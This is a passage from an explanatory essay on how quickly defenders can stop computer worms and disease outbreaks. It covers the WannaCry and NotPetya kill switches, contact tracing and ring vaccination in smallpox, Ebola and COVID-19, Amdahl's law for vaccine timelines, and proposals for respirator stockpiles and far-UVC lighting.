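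| Analysts | Independent searchers | Searchers with a shared blind spot | No switch exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 0% |
| 300 | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 50% | 0% |

Beyond the first hundred or so, a few people with unusual methods would add more to the second group than hundreds of additional members.

For WannaCry, a 1% chance per analyst is probably far too low. If each competent analyst with a copy of the worm had even a 50% chance of trying to register the address that day, there was a 97% chance that at least one of five analysts working independently would try. WannaCry is therefore evidence that a handful of specialists can be enough, but it provides little evidence of what hundreds can do when a weakness is hard to find.

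More analysts can still save time. If they work independently and at the same pace, doubling their number halves the average wait for the first discovery. Against a worm that doubles every hour, finding the switch after three hours instead of six leaves only an eighth as many infected machines, as long as growth stays exponential. Doubling the repair staff would gain only one doubling time, or one hour in this example, instead of three. However many analysts there are, somebody still has to obtain a copy of the worm and run it before they can study the results.

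If researchers are almost certain to find an obvious switch, as Grooten believes, a careful attacker has good reason to leave it out. Having more analysts would then improve the chance of finding a switch but also make switches rarer. A worm whose copies differ might also have no single weakness that defenders could exploit in all of them.

### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry, a similar-looking attack called NotPetya began in Ukraine. It also used EternalBlue, along with a second Windows flaw that the March patch had closed. But according to CISA's *Petya Ransomware* (2017), NotPetya's most effective method in most cases was to steal passwords from one machine and use them to log in to others, which worked on patched machines too. The US government attributed the attack to the Russian military.

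The attackers used the automatic updates of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax accounting program, to deliver NotPetya to a large number of machines at once, so it did not have to grow from a few first victims. They had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc as early as April. Microsoft (2017) counted more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine that encountered the worm, and then saw infections in 64 other countries. From each starting point, NotPetya spread only through the local network. An hour after infection, it restarted the machine and made it unusable. Hutchins therefore saw little risk of new infections more than an hour after the attack (MalwareTech, *Petya Ransomware Attack*, 2017).

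Researchers also searched NotPetya for weaknesses, and Amit Serper of the security company Cybereason found one. The program checked for a file with a particular name in the Windows folder and did not encrypt the machine if the file was there. Several other researchers confirmed this. Wordfence (2017) reported the discovery at 3.19 p.m. Pacific time, which was after 1 a.m. in Kyiv, and said it was at most a couple of hours old.

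But someone had to create the file by hand on each machine, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Vaccine Now Available* pointed out, and do so before NotPetya arrived. The Morris worm had a similar weakness, the directory that Purdue's staff found in 1988. Some companies announced that they had found a kill switch for NotPetya, but Hutchins dismissed the claims as "nothing more than PR". Nobody could trigger their switch remotely, and he thought even a real one would be futile because the damage was already done.

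Inside a single company, NotPetya was close to a single-use attack, even though it copied itself. An executive at the shipping company Maersk told Computer Weekly that the attack infected 55,000 users' machines and 7,000 servers there within seven minutes, by which time it had "basically run out of things to infect". If NotPetya had contained a remote switch like WannaCry's, and someone had found it after the same six hours, the discovery would have come far too late for Maersk.

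Maersk needed three months to get fully back online. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) reports that a power cut in Lagos shortened the recovery by as much as four weeks, presumably because the outage kept equipment there offline while the worm spread. This was luck, and having more analysts could not have produced it.

NotPetya had no remote switch, but it also differed from WannaCry in its release, range and speed, so comparing the two cannot show how much difference the switch alone made. One discovery stopped WannaCry almost everywhere at once, while skilled people who quickly found a real weakness in NotPetya still saved very few machines. These two cases cannot show how often worms contain a switch that defenders can trigger remotely. Defenders found none in Code Red, Slammer, Blaster or Conficker, which suggests that WannaCry was unusual, but a handful of famous worms is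 too small a sample for a reliable estimate. If one worm in five had such a switch, 300 independent analysts, each with a 1% chance of finding it, would stop about 19% of worms, and ten times as many analysts would stop about 20%.

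## Outbreaks stopped by tracing, isolation and ring vaccination

Health workers have to stop an outbreak patient by patient, because diseases have no kill switch like WannaCry's. This takes many people doing much the same job. They find the sick, isolate them and trace everyone they have met. In 2003 this work ended SARS, a new and often fatal lung infection, before anybody had a vaccine. Far more people took part in 2020, but they failed to end COVID-19, which a related virus causes.

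### Which outbreaks isolation can stop

In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (2004), Christophe Fraser and colleagues tried to explain why SARS could be stopped. According to *Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19*, they considered two measures that work without a vaccine: isolating people with symptoms, and tracing and quarantining their contacts. They identified three important quantities: R; the average time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes, which sets how fast responders have to work; and the share of transmission that happens before symptoms or without them.

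Call that share θ. If everyone isolates perfectly at the first symptom, only the early transmission is left, and each case infects Rθ others. Isolation alone can then stop the outbreak only if θ is below 1/R. If isolation is imperfect and prevents a fraction ε of the later transmission, each case infects

R[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)]

Suppose R is 3. If nobody infects others before symptoms, isolating people when symptoms appear has to prevent just over two-thirds of transmission to stop the outbreak, which an ordinary hospital system might manage. If a fifth of transmission comes before symptoms, isolation has to prevent more than five-sixths of the rest. If a third does, even perfect isolation can't bring R below 1.

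People with SARS were not contagious before they had recognisable symptoms, which *Avian Influenza* calls the major reason the disease was contained quickly. SARS reached Asia, Australia, Europe and North America within half a year, but it killed fewer than 800 people. Some patients may even have had symptoms before they became contagious, in which case testing people with symptoms could find them before they infected anyone. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* suggests this as a reason SARS was far easier to control than COVID-19.

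*Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* cites an estimate, based on 40 pairs of patients, that a third to a half of COVID-19 transmission happened before symptoms. With the original virus's R of 3.3, each case would still have infected 1.1 to 1.65 others even if every patient had been perfectly isolated at the first symptom. To stop the outbreak, tracers therefore had to reach people who did not yet feel ill. At the upper figure, they had to prevent about 40% of the transmission before symptoms, and more if isolation sometimes failed.

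These figures may be too pessimistic, because isolation raises the share of transmission that happens early. People with symptoms infect fewer others once they isolate, so early transmission makes up more of the remaining total. An estimate made after isolation has begun can therefore make an outbreak look harder to stop than it was at the start.

### Smallpox

Smallpox was well suited to tracing, isolation and ring vaccination because patients infected few people before they fell ill, their rash was easy to recognise, and vaccination within a few days of exposure could still prevent the disease or make it milder.

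When the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its smallpox eradication campaign in 1967, the main plan was still to vaccinate at least 80% of people in affected countries. In late 1966, William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, had too little vaccine for a mass campaign, so he instead asked missionaries with radios to report cases and vaccinated people around each one. Smallpox disappeared from the region within months, although less than half the population had been vaccinated.

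In *ring vaccination*, responders vaccinate the contacts of each known case and the contacts' contacts. Suppose a city of a million people has ten smallpox patients and R is 5. Mass vaccination would have to make 800,000 people immune to bring R down to 1. If each patient has 100 contacts and contacts of contacts, ring vaccination needs only 1,000 doses, given to the people the virus is likely to reach next. Mass campaigns also tended to miss the same groups, such as migrants and people in slums, so smallpox could persist among them even where average coverage was high.

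Whether ring vaccination needs fewer vaccinations than mass vaccination depends on finding patients while there are few of them. With 10,000 patients, rings of 100 people could cover the whole city, and nobody vaccinates the contacts of a patient who hasn't been found. In India, more than 100,000 health workers searched house to house for smallpox cases in 1974. India had its last case in 1975, and the world's last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977. Earlier mass vaccination campaigns also helped by making many people immune, which lowered R.

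### The Ebola vaccine trial in Guinea

During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–16, researchers tested ring vaccination in a randomised trial, which nobody had done for smallpox. Ebola spreads through the body fluids of people who are ill with it or have died of it. Phil Krause writes in *Alternative approaches to phase III clinical trials for vaccine efficacy and licensure* that the trial's design drew on smallpox eradication.

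*Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease* (Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues, 2017) describes how the trial formed and randomised its rings. When a laboratory confirmed a case, the team listed a ring of all the patient's contacts and their contacts, including people who were away that day. The team archived the list before randomly assigning the ring to vaccination immediately or 21 days later, so nobody could choose whom to list based on the ring's assignment. An independent statistician generated the sequence of assignments. Children, pregnant or breastfeeding women and severely ill people did not get the vaccine.

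*The ring vaccination trial* explains that the researchers used delayed vaccination as the comparison because many people in Guinea and abroad objected to giving a placebo to those at risk when a promising vaccine was available. Without a placebo, participants and staff knew who had received the vaccine.

The main comparison left out cases in the first ten days, because some people had caught the virus before the team arrived and nobody knew how quickly the vaccine worked. After that, none of the 2,108 people who were vaccinated immediately developed Ebola, compared with ten of the 1,429 in the delayed group. *Use of Ebola Vaccine*, a set of recommendations for the United States, gives an estimated efficacy of 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63.5% to 100%.

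The evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of participants, because all ten cases came from four of the 98 rings, and people in one ring can infect each other. If the vaccine had been useless, the chance of all ten cases falling in the delayed group would have been about one in 9,000, assuming the cases were independent. The chance of all four affected rings falling in that group would have been about one in 17, assuming equal numbers of rings in each group. Krause notes that the trial missed the statistical threshold set in advance, but that several ways of analysing the data all pointed to a substantial benefit.

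The trial later offered immediate vaccination to further rings. Again, nobody vaccinated in these rings fell ill after the tenth day, but there was no delayed group to compare them with.

To stop an outbreak, protecting the whole ring matters more than protecting only the people vaccinated. *Ring vaccination with rVSV-ZEBOV under expanded access in response to an outbreak* gives an interim estimate of 75% protection for whole rings, including unvaccinated members, with an interval from −7% to 94%. This is encouraging but does not rule out zero effect. Because the trial compared early with late vaccination, it cannot show what tracing and isolation achieve by themselves.

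### The missing COVID-19 cases in England

An accident in England provided a test of contact tracing. Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, 15,861 positive COVID-19 tests failed to reach the national tracing system because a spreadsheet ran out of rows. The patients still got their results and advice to isolate on time, but tracers called their contacts late.

The economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber compared areas of England by how many of their cases had gone missing. They reasoned that the error had affected areas more or less at random, so areas with similar epidemics should have developed alike if the delay did not matter. They estimated that the delay led to more than 125,000 extra infections and over 1,500 extra deaths. But areas with many cases were likely to lose many, so the result depends on how well they adjusted for how each area's epidemic was already developing.

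*Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) followed individual patients and found a much smaller effect. It compared 15,285 of the delayed patients with 43,742 others whose records had arrived normally in the same few days. For the delayed patients, tracing took six days from the test instead of three. The delay should matter most for people who met someone a delayed patient had infected. Outside the household, 7.9% of these people caught the virus, compared with 5.9% in the other group. There was no clear difference when household contacts were included, and about 3% of people in both groups went to hospital. Deaths were too rare for a useful comparison.

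The estimates are hard to reconcile. Fetzer and Graeber's figure amounts to about eight extra infections per delayed case. Most of these could have come later, as the first extra infections led to others. If each infection leads to 1.3 more five days later, one extra infection grows to a total of about 24 in five weeks, so one extra early infection for every three delayed cases would be enough. But a difference of two percentage points produces that many only if each delayed case has about 17 such contacts outside the household, and most of the contacts people reported lived with them. The individual records may also miss some of the harm, because they leave out contacts whom nobody named and because some infections caused by the delay could have ended up in the comparison group.

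Other research on COVID-19 does not settle how well tracing worked. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* found 12 British modelling studies and one natural experiment. All 12 models showed a modest benefit from tracing done well, but the natural experiment, which concerned a failure of the tracing system, did not suggest a benefit. The review calls the evidence inconclusive. *Effectiveness of testing, contact tracing and isolation interventions among the general population* includes an analysis of 313 Chinese cities, in which stricter tracing was associated with fewer new cases. However, strict tracing is also easier when there are few cases, so low case numbers may partly explain the stricter tracing.

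The English error shows the effect of a three-day delay, not of a change in the number of tracers. It happened when the country was reporting about 8,200 cases a day and tracers completed tracing for only 58% of the contacts of patients the error did not affect. A three-day delay could matter far more at the start of an outbreak, when tracers can still find nearly everyone.

### Kasai in 2025

Responders had that chance in Kasai, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), in 2025. The first known Ebola patient entered hospital in Bulape on 20 August, according to the wiki article *2025 Kasaï Province Ebola outbreak*. A laboratory in the capital, Kinshasa, tested samples on 3 September, and the government declared an outbreak the next day. By then 15 people had died, including four health workers, according to ReliefWeb's *DR Congo* (2025).

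WHO deployed 112 experts and frontline responders to support the Congolese staff. Kahondwa (2026) writes in *Three months to halt Ebola* that the country also had 2,000 doses of vaccine ready in Kinshasa. Teams first vaccinated health workers, each patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts, then the surrounding communities. They vaccinated more than 47,500 people, or about 740 for each case. On 12 October they saw 91% of the 572 contacts they had to check, according to WHO (2025). The outbreak ended with 64 cases and 45 deaths, all linked to one health district.

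*Seven Strategies Implemented in Response to the 16th Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak* (Mwamba, Angendu and colleagues, 2025) credits the large number of field epidemiologists and an agreement with the heads of local clans. The clan heads promised to help find contacts and encourage vaccination. In return, the responders improved the food in treatment centres and treated other diseases free of charge. It also helped that local widows spend a period of mourning in seclusion, where tracers could easily find them. Many of the paper's authors worked for the organisations that ran the response, so they were partly judging their own work.

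The responders' contribution is hard to separate from luck. An outbreak in the same part of Kasai in 2008 also lasted 88 days and caused only 32 cases, years before a vaccine was available. The 2007 outbreak there lasted 230 days and caused 264 cases.

### Eastern Congo and its neighbours in 2026

The next Ebola outbreak in the DRC became the second largest in history. Its cause is the rare Bundibugyo virus, which has no approved vaccine or treatment. The government declared the outbreak on 15 May 2026, but genetic sequencing later indicated that it had begun in February, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026). Doctors had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid.

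*Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* lists possible warnings, including a suspected Ebola case in North Kivu on 9 March for which the laboratory results remained unresolved. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) explains that the tests most widely available in the DRC do not reliably detect Bundibugyo virus, and that samples had to travel to Kinshasa. More doctors with the same tests might not have found the outbreak much sooner.

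| | Kasai, 2025 | Eastern DRC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to declaration | 15 days from the first known admission | About three months from the estimated start |
| Known size at declaration | 15 deaths | 246 suspected cases, 65 deaths |
| Vaccine | Doses already in the country | None approved for this virus |
| Contacts to follow | 572 on 12 October | 26,850 on 26 August |
| Share seen that day | 91% | 82% |
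| Result | 64 cases, over in 88 days | 12,550 confirmed cases by 2 December, still spreading |

The response has grown a great deal. On 1 July, the two worst-hit provinces had 10,821 contacts, with follow-up rates of 81 to 83%, according to *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak and Cross-Border Response*. WHO (2026) reports that eight weeks later, teams across the country saw 22,091 contacts in a single day, which kept the rate at about 82%. In October and November, the rate was still between 79 and 84%.

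But most new patients were never on the contact list. Kabasele, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Notes from the Field*, report that in July only 15 to 20% of new cases were already known to tracers as contacts, against a target of more than 90%. In August health authorities implied 30 to 40%. If a fifth of new patients come from the list, visiting every listed person can lower R by at most a fifth. To lower it further, investigators have to find out whom each patient met. In August they were identifying an average of 10.6 contacts per case, about half the target. By contrast, Kenya had just released 20 people from quarantine and still had 98 others in it when WHO's *Twenty contacts of Kenya’s first Ebola case released from quarantine* (2026) came out in October.

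Extra staff cannot easily fix this where armed groups threaten them or families hide the sick. Some health workers were on strike over unpaid wages, and 59% of confirmed deaths occurred outside treatment units. Treatment beds were also in the wrong places, with only 64% occupied nationally while some units were at 140% of capacity. An approved vaccine would help but probably would not be enough by itself. The 2018–20 outbreak in the same region lasted nearly two years even though responders vaccinated about 300,000 people.

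In September the Congolese government said the outbreak was under control, while WHO called it "uncontrolled", according to Xinhua's *DR Congo says Ebola outbreak "under control" despite persistent risks* (2026). Confirmed cases averaged about 74 a day in July, 81 in August and 67 between 10 September and 2 December, the date of the latest figures in WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). These counts fit neither successful containment nor continued exponential growth. The response and people's own caution may have brought R down to about 1 but not clearly below it. The counts may instead have levelled off because testing did, since in August laboratories tested only 72% of the alerts that investigators had judged genuine.

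The same virus did not spread widely in Uganda. Fifteen people brought it from the DRC, and only five others caught it there, all of them contacts or health workers linked to the imported cases (Xinhua's *WHO, Africa CDC declare end of Ebola outbreak in Uganda* (2026)). The 20 patients infected an average of 0.25 others in the country, even though there was no approved vaccine. Ugandan responders knew which virus to look for and had few enough patients to trace each one's contacts.

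### Many outbreaks at once

Nearly all this evidence comes from natural outbreaks, which usually start with one or a few infections in one place. An attacker could release a disease in many cities on the same day.

Responders would then have to divide the people and supplies that they can now send to one place. Ten outbreaks like the one in Kasai, handled the same way, would need 1,120 WHO staff and about 475,000 doses of vaccine. Kahondwa puts the entire global stockpile of Ebola vaccine at about 500,000 doses. If response capacity is fixed, facing 16 equal outbreaks instead of one puts responders as far behind as starting four doubling times late on a single outbreak.

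They would also have to contain every outbreak. Suppose a well-staffed team has a 95% chance of containing any one outbreak. Even if every outbreak gets such a team, the chance of containing all of them is 60% for 10 outbreaks and 36% for 20. An uncontained outbreak can then spread to places that have already stopped theirs.

Natural outbreaks also often die out by chance, which makes responses look more effective in the historical record than they were. *Epidemiologic Determinants for Modeling Pneumonic Plague Outbreaks* found that control measures worked in all but one of the pneumonic plague outbreaks it examined. It uses a geometric distribution to model how many people each patient infects, in which many patients infect nobody. With that distribution and an R of 1.3, an outbreak that starts with one patient has a 77% chance of dying out without any response. The chance that ten separate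 outbreaks all do so is only 7%.

A larger number of outbreaks would help responders in one way, because a doctor somewhere would be more likely to recognise one early, and every other city would then know what to look for. Uganda had such a warning, but its imported cases came from a known source. After a simultaneous release, the other cities' outbreaks would be as old as the first one discovered, and responders there would still have to find patients who had been infecting people in the meantime.

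## Vaccines, protective equipment and steps that more people cannot shorten

When an outbreak has more cases than contact tracers can follow, a vaccine can still bring R below 1 without anyone having to find every patient. But someone has to develop the vaccine first, and parts of that work take as long with a thousand workers as with ten.

Other parts of the work go faster with more people. Suppose a country wants to give two injections to each of 60 million people, and one vaccinator can give 100 a day. With 10,000 vaccinators this takes 120 days, and with 40,000 it takes 30. More workers can also speed up sewing masks and, if there are enough factories, making doses. But nobody can test a vaccine before it is designed, or fill vials in a factory before it is built. A volunteer's body also needs weeks to develop immunity, however many doctors are running the trial.

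### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a formula for work that can only partly be shared. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, who designed computers at IBM, argued that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can be split between them. If one team would take time T, and a share s of the work cannot be divided, then n teams take

T × [s + (1 − s)/n]

As n grows, the time approaches sT but never falls below it. As an illustration, a vaccine programme might take one team 300 days, with 40% of the work impossible to divide.

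| Teams | Days needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 300 |
| 2 | 210 |
| 10 | 138 |
| 100 | 122 |
| Unlimited | 120 |

Adding a second team saves 90 days, but going from ten teams to 100 saves only 16. With ten teams, cutting the work that can't be split between teams from 120 days to 60 would save far more time than any number of extra teams could. If cases of a disease doubled every week, they would double 17 times in those 120 days, as long as there were enough people left to infect.

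The formula is too optimistic in assuming that sharing out work takes no extra effort. For example, the Conficker Working Group's mailing list grew too large for making decisions. The formula is also too pessimistic for projects in which two indivisible steps can run at the same time because neither needs the other's result. People can also do some of the work before the outbreak. The COVID-19 vaccines benefited from both simultaneous steps and earlier work.

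### From genome to vaccine in 2020

The first Covid-19 vaccines to pass a large trial used mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The injection gets the body to produce a fragment of the virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. Designers therefore need only the virus's genetic sequence to start work. The timetable below follows the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the first to be ready, and the early steps of Moderna's.

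| Date in 2020 | Days after genome | Step | What it had to wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | 0 | Scientists release the genome | |
| 13 January | 3 | Moderna and US government researchers finish their design | The genome |
| 16 March | 66 | First volunteer gets Moderna's vaccine | A batch fit for use in people |
| 23 April | 104 | First volunteers get a Pfizer–BioNTech candidate | A batch fit for use in people |
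| 27 July | 199 | Both final-stage trials begin | Early safety results and a choice of dose |
| 9 November | 304 | Pfizer and BioNTech announce that their vaccine works | Enough COVID-19 cases among the volunteers |
| 2 December | 327 | Britain authorises it | The trial results |
| 8 December | 333 | Britain gives its first dose outside a trial | Authorisation and delivery |

The companies saved months by overlapping steps that normally follow one another. Some animal tests ran alongside the first trials in people. Pfizer and BioNTech combined the second and third stages of testing in one trial, and the British regulator reviewed their data as it came in. Companies and governments also paid for large-scale production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and would have had to throw the doses away if the trials had failed.

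Much of the final trial could not be run in parallel or divided among more people. Volunteers had two injections 21 days apart, and the main result counted only cases that began at least seven days after the second. The US regulator also wanted half the volunteers to have at least two months of safety follow-up after their last injection. The 21 days and the two months together took up about 82 of the 116 days between the start of the trial and the companies' US application on 20 November. Recruiting every volunteer on the first day would have saved five weeks at most.

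More volunteers did help with one part of the trial. The researchers could not tell whether the vaccine worked until enough volunteers had caught COVID-19. Of the roughly 43,000 who took part, 170 did, eight of whom had received the vaccine and 162 a placebo. With twice as many volunteers, these cases would have accumulated about twice as fast. Cases also accumulate faster when a disease is spreading quickly, so researchers can then find out sooner whether a vaccine works.

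A government can approve a vaccine sooner by accepting less evidence. Russia registered its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020, before the large trial had begun and almost four months before Britain first authorised a COVID-19 vaccine. Sputnik V later appeared to work well, but nobody could have known that in August.

Preparing factories also took time. BioNTech agreed to buy an existing plant in Marburg, Germany, in September 2020 and began making vaccine there the following February. The 327 days also exclude the work researchers had been doing on coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak and on mRNA for even longer.

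*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) fitted a model of the epidemic to deaths in 185 countries and territories, then estimated how many more people would have died without vaccines. Using officially reported COVID-19 deaths, it estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year, with a range of 13.7 to 15.9 million. Official counts missed many deaths, so the paper also used excess deaths, the number above what would be normal. That raised the estimate to 19.8 million, a 63% reduction in deaths, according to CIDRAP's *COVID-19 vaccines saved an estimated 20 million lives in 1 year*. These figures imply that more than 11 million people died that year despite the vaccines.

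Estimates like these depend on assumptions about what people would have done without a vaccine. If rising deaths would have persuaded more of them to stay at home, vaccination saved fewer lives than estimated. Even so, a vaccine that arrived 11 months after the genome probably saved millions of people, so a defence that comes too late to stop an outbreak can still be well worth having.

### The 100 Days Mission

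The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) defines a vaccine as ready when it has emergency authorisation and is prepared for production at scale. At that point, most people would still have to wait for a dose. In the earlier example, 10,000 vaccinators would need another 120 days even if all the doses were already available.

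Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, modelled what the mission could have achieved in the last pandemic. CEPI, the vaccine-funding coalition that commissioned the research, reports in *The 100 Days Mission* that safe and effective vaccines could have averted 8.3 million excess deaths by the end of 2021 if they had been available by April 2020, 100 days after the release of the genome. Of those deaths, 4.8 million would have been averted in lower- and middle-income countries. In *Imperial modelling shows 100 Days Mission could have saved 8 million lives*, van Elsland reports that 15.7 million hospital admissions could also have been avoided in those countries.

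Investing in manufacturing and health systems as well, which is work that more people can share, would have raised the number of averted deaths to 11 million, according to a summary by VaccineNation. Barnsley, a research student at the London public health school LSHTM, said in a statement from the school that better infrastructure and fairer distribution would save lives in future pandemics too. In Watson and colleagues' model, by contrast, meeting WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of people in every country by the end of 2021 would have saved only about 600,000 more lives. The two figures come from different scenarios, but they suggest that extra vaccinators and factories save many more lives when the vaccine arrives early.

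The modelling assumes that a vaccine is possible, but HIV still has none after four decades of research. The modelling also counts time from when scientists released the genome, weeks after the virus began spreading in Wuhan. In eastern Congo in 2026, the Ebola outbreak went unrecognised for about three months, so even a vaccine that met the target would have arrived more than six months after the outbreak began. There was still no approved vaccine on 2 December, 201 days after the declaration.

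The only way to fit the indivisible steps into 100 days is to do much of the work beforehand. Developers can test vaccines against known members of each dangerous virus family, then adapt the closest one when a new relative appears. They can also reuse manufacturing methods that regulators already know. Progress has been slow. In January 2026, the Secretariat judged the target "not yet achievable in many areas". Since its previous scorecard, only three vaccine candidates for the diseases it tracks had moved to a later stage of testing. The Ebola and Rift Valley fever candidates had entered the second stage, and the mpox candidate had entered the third.

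In the 2024 financial year, research funding fell by 18% for COVID-19 and by 29% for the other priority diseases that the Secretariat tracked. H5N1 bird flu, which has infected American poultry and dairy cattle and occasionally people, received about $50 million, similar to what SARS and MERS research received before COVID-19. Funding for methods that could work against many diseases rose by 21%, but the US government was the largest funder of that work too, so the increase was vulnerable to a change in US policy.

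### Equipment that is already in place

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt argues that even a successful 100 Days Mission could be too slow. He points to the omicron variant of COVID-19, which scientists in South Africa sequenced on 11 November 2021. Within 100 days it had infected a quarter of the US population and as much as half of Europe's. He expects a virus released in several airports at once to spread even faster. Omicron was unusually contagious, and a slower disease would leave more time for a vaccine, but planners cannot count on that because an attacker could choose the disease.

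Esvelt therefore wants defences that work against almost any germ and are in place before anyone knows which one is coming. Like the computers that were immune to the Morris worm, a good air filter works against a new virus from the first day.

His main proposal is to stockpile respirators for the workers who keep food, water, power, policing and healthcare going. He estimates that they make up about a tenth of the US population, and that half of them work in healthcare. The most suitable type would be an improved powered respirator, in which a battery-driven pump blows filtered air into a mask. If measles patients give off as much virus as he assumes, someone sharing a small room with one might be exposed to 10,000 infectious units. A perfect powered respirator, used correctly, would cut that to between one and six, which could still be enough to infect someone. He suggests adding germicidal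 lights inside the device to inactivate the remaining virus.

Respirators for essential workers could keep essential supplies running, so that everyone else could stay at home for longer. That would lower R much further than the respirators would by themselves, and it would give vaccine developers time to finish the steps that they cannot shorten. The respirators alone would not stop an outbreak. If they fully protected a seventh of the population, and those workers had an average number of contacts, an R of 3 would fall only to about 2.6.

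Esvelt puts the cost of stockpiling and delivering enough equipment for a seventh of the population at under $300 per person. It is unclear whether this means per worker, which would total about $15 billion for a country of 340 million people, or per resident, which would total about $102 billion. The estimate is also uncertain because nobody had developed affordable equipment that met his requirements when he made it.

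A stockpile also needs upkeep because batteries and rubber seals deteriorate, but governments tend to lose interest between emergencies. The United States used up much of its national stock of respirator masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced it when COVID-19 arrived. The equipment also has to reach millions of workers within days of a warning. Esvelt's plan does not depend on developing a vaccine quickly, but he accepts that it needs an early-warning system. He proposes testing sewage from airports and arriving flights for any genetic sequence that is becoming more common.

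People also have to wear the protective equipment. Esvelt says it must be very comfortable, "ideally even stylish", and show most of the face. It should also keep working when someone lifts the mask to adjust it, and be safe to take off when its outside is contaminated. Workers may well wear a respirator for a whole shift during an outbreak that kills a large share of those infected. They are less likely to do so for months against a disease that most of them expect to survive, even though such a disease can kill millions.

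Cleaner indoor air does not require such cooperation. Better ventilation helps, but matching the ventilation of aircraft, which change their air more than 20 times an hour, is expensive and often noisy. Esvelt is more hopeful about ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 200 to 230 nanometres, often called far-UVC, which kills viruses and bacteria but hardly penetrates the outer layer of human skin and eyes. Common infections cost the United States an estimated $300 billion in 2017, so employers might install far-UVC lamps to reduce sick leave, and the lamps would also protect against a pandemic.

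The lamps are least effective during conversation. At the higher of two current exposure limits, Esvelt estimates that the light would eliminate over 99% of the germs in fine airborne particles within five minutes, but only about 5% of those in droplets during the one second the droplets might take to reach another person. He suggests brighter lights that switch on only when someone speaks or coughs, if further research finds them safe. For a disease as contagious as measles, he expects the existing type of lamp not to be enough on its own.

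Cost is another obstacle. In 2022 Esvelt estimated that the existing lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square metres, and cheaper light-emitting diodes would have to become at least 50 times more efficient to compete. There was also no direct evidence then that the light reduces infections among people. He proposed a trial in which employers install lamps at many sites and switch them on at a randomly chosen half.

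### Capacity in 2026

WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding, on 20 May 2025. The agreement cannot take effect until they also agree on an annex about how countries share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and drugs developed from them (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

Many poorer countries will not promise to share samples and genetic sequences unless they are sure of getting something in return. African countries have proposed that pathogens and data stay under national or regional control. A manufacturer would get access only after accepting the terms for using the data and signing a contract with WHO to share the benefits. Pakistan's delegate responded to the view that manufacturers can get the sequences anyway by saying that having a sequence available somewhere is not the same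 as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it. Negotiators missed their May 2026 target, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that they now aim to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027.

The dispute is about the release of the COVID-19 virus's genome, the step on which all the others depend. If scientists had released it a month later, vaccine designers would have started a month later too, and extra laboratory staff could have recovered little of the lost time.

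The United States, which has funded much of the world's preparation, has cut back. On 5 August 2025 the US health department, HHS, announced it was ending 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although the Secretariat thinks this figure is probably the most the contracts could have paid. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the data showed that these vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections" such as COVID-19 and flu. His claim is about infections, whereas Watson and colleagues estimated deaths, and did so for all types of COVID-19 vaccine. A vaccine that lets many infections through is a poor way to bring R below 1 but can still save many lives.

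HHS had already cancelled a contract worth nearly $600 million for Moderna to develop a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. The department said it would instead fund other methods, including whole-virus vaccines. These can work well, but manufacturers have to grow the virus first. Most flu vaccines are still made from virus grown in chicken eggs, and production alone takes about six months, well over 100 days.

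The cuts did not end mRNA work in the United States. HHS let some late-stage projects finish, and in August 2026 the US drug regulator cleared Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine. Pecci (2026), in *FDA nod is just the first hurdle*, warns that public scepticism about mRNA could limit the vaccine's use. Still, a company that makes an mRNA flu vaccine every year keeps staff and factories that it could switch to a new virus. Government preparation seems harder to replace. CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website* describes the national institute for infectious diseases retreating from this work. Experts expect the retreat to weaken the US response to future threats.

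AI has sped up some of the remaining research. The Secretariat says AI is improving how researchers choose which part of a virus a vaccine should target, search for existing drugs that might work against a new disease, and monitor disease. The Secretariat names CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine and VaxSeer, an MIT system for choosing flu vaccine strains, but gives no figure for the time saved. It also warns that AI tools for biological design could make dangerous pathogens easier to create.

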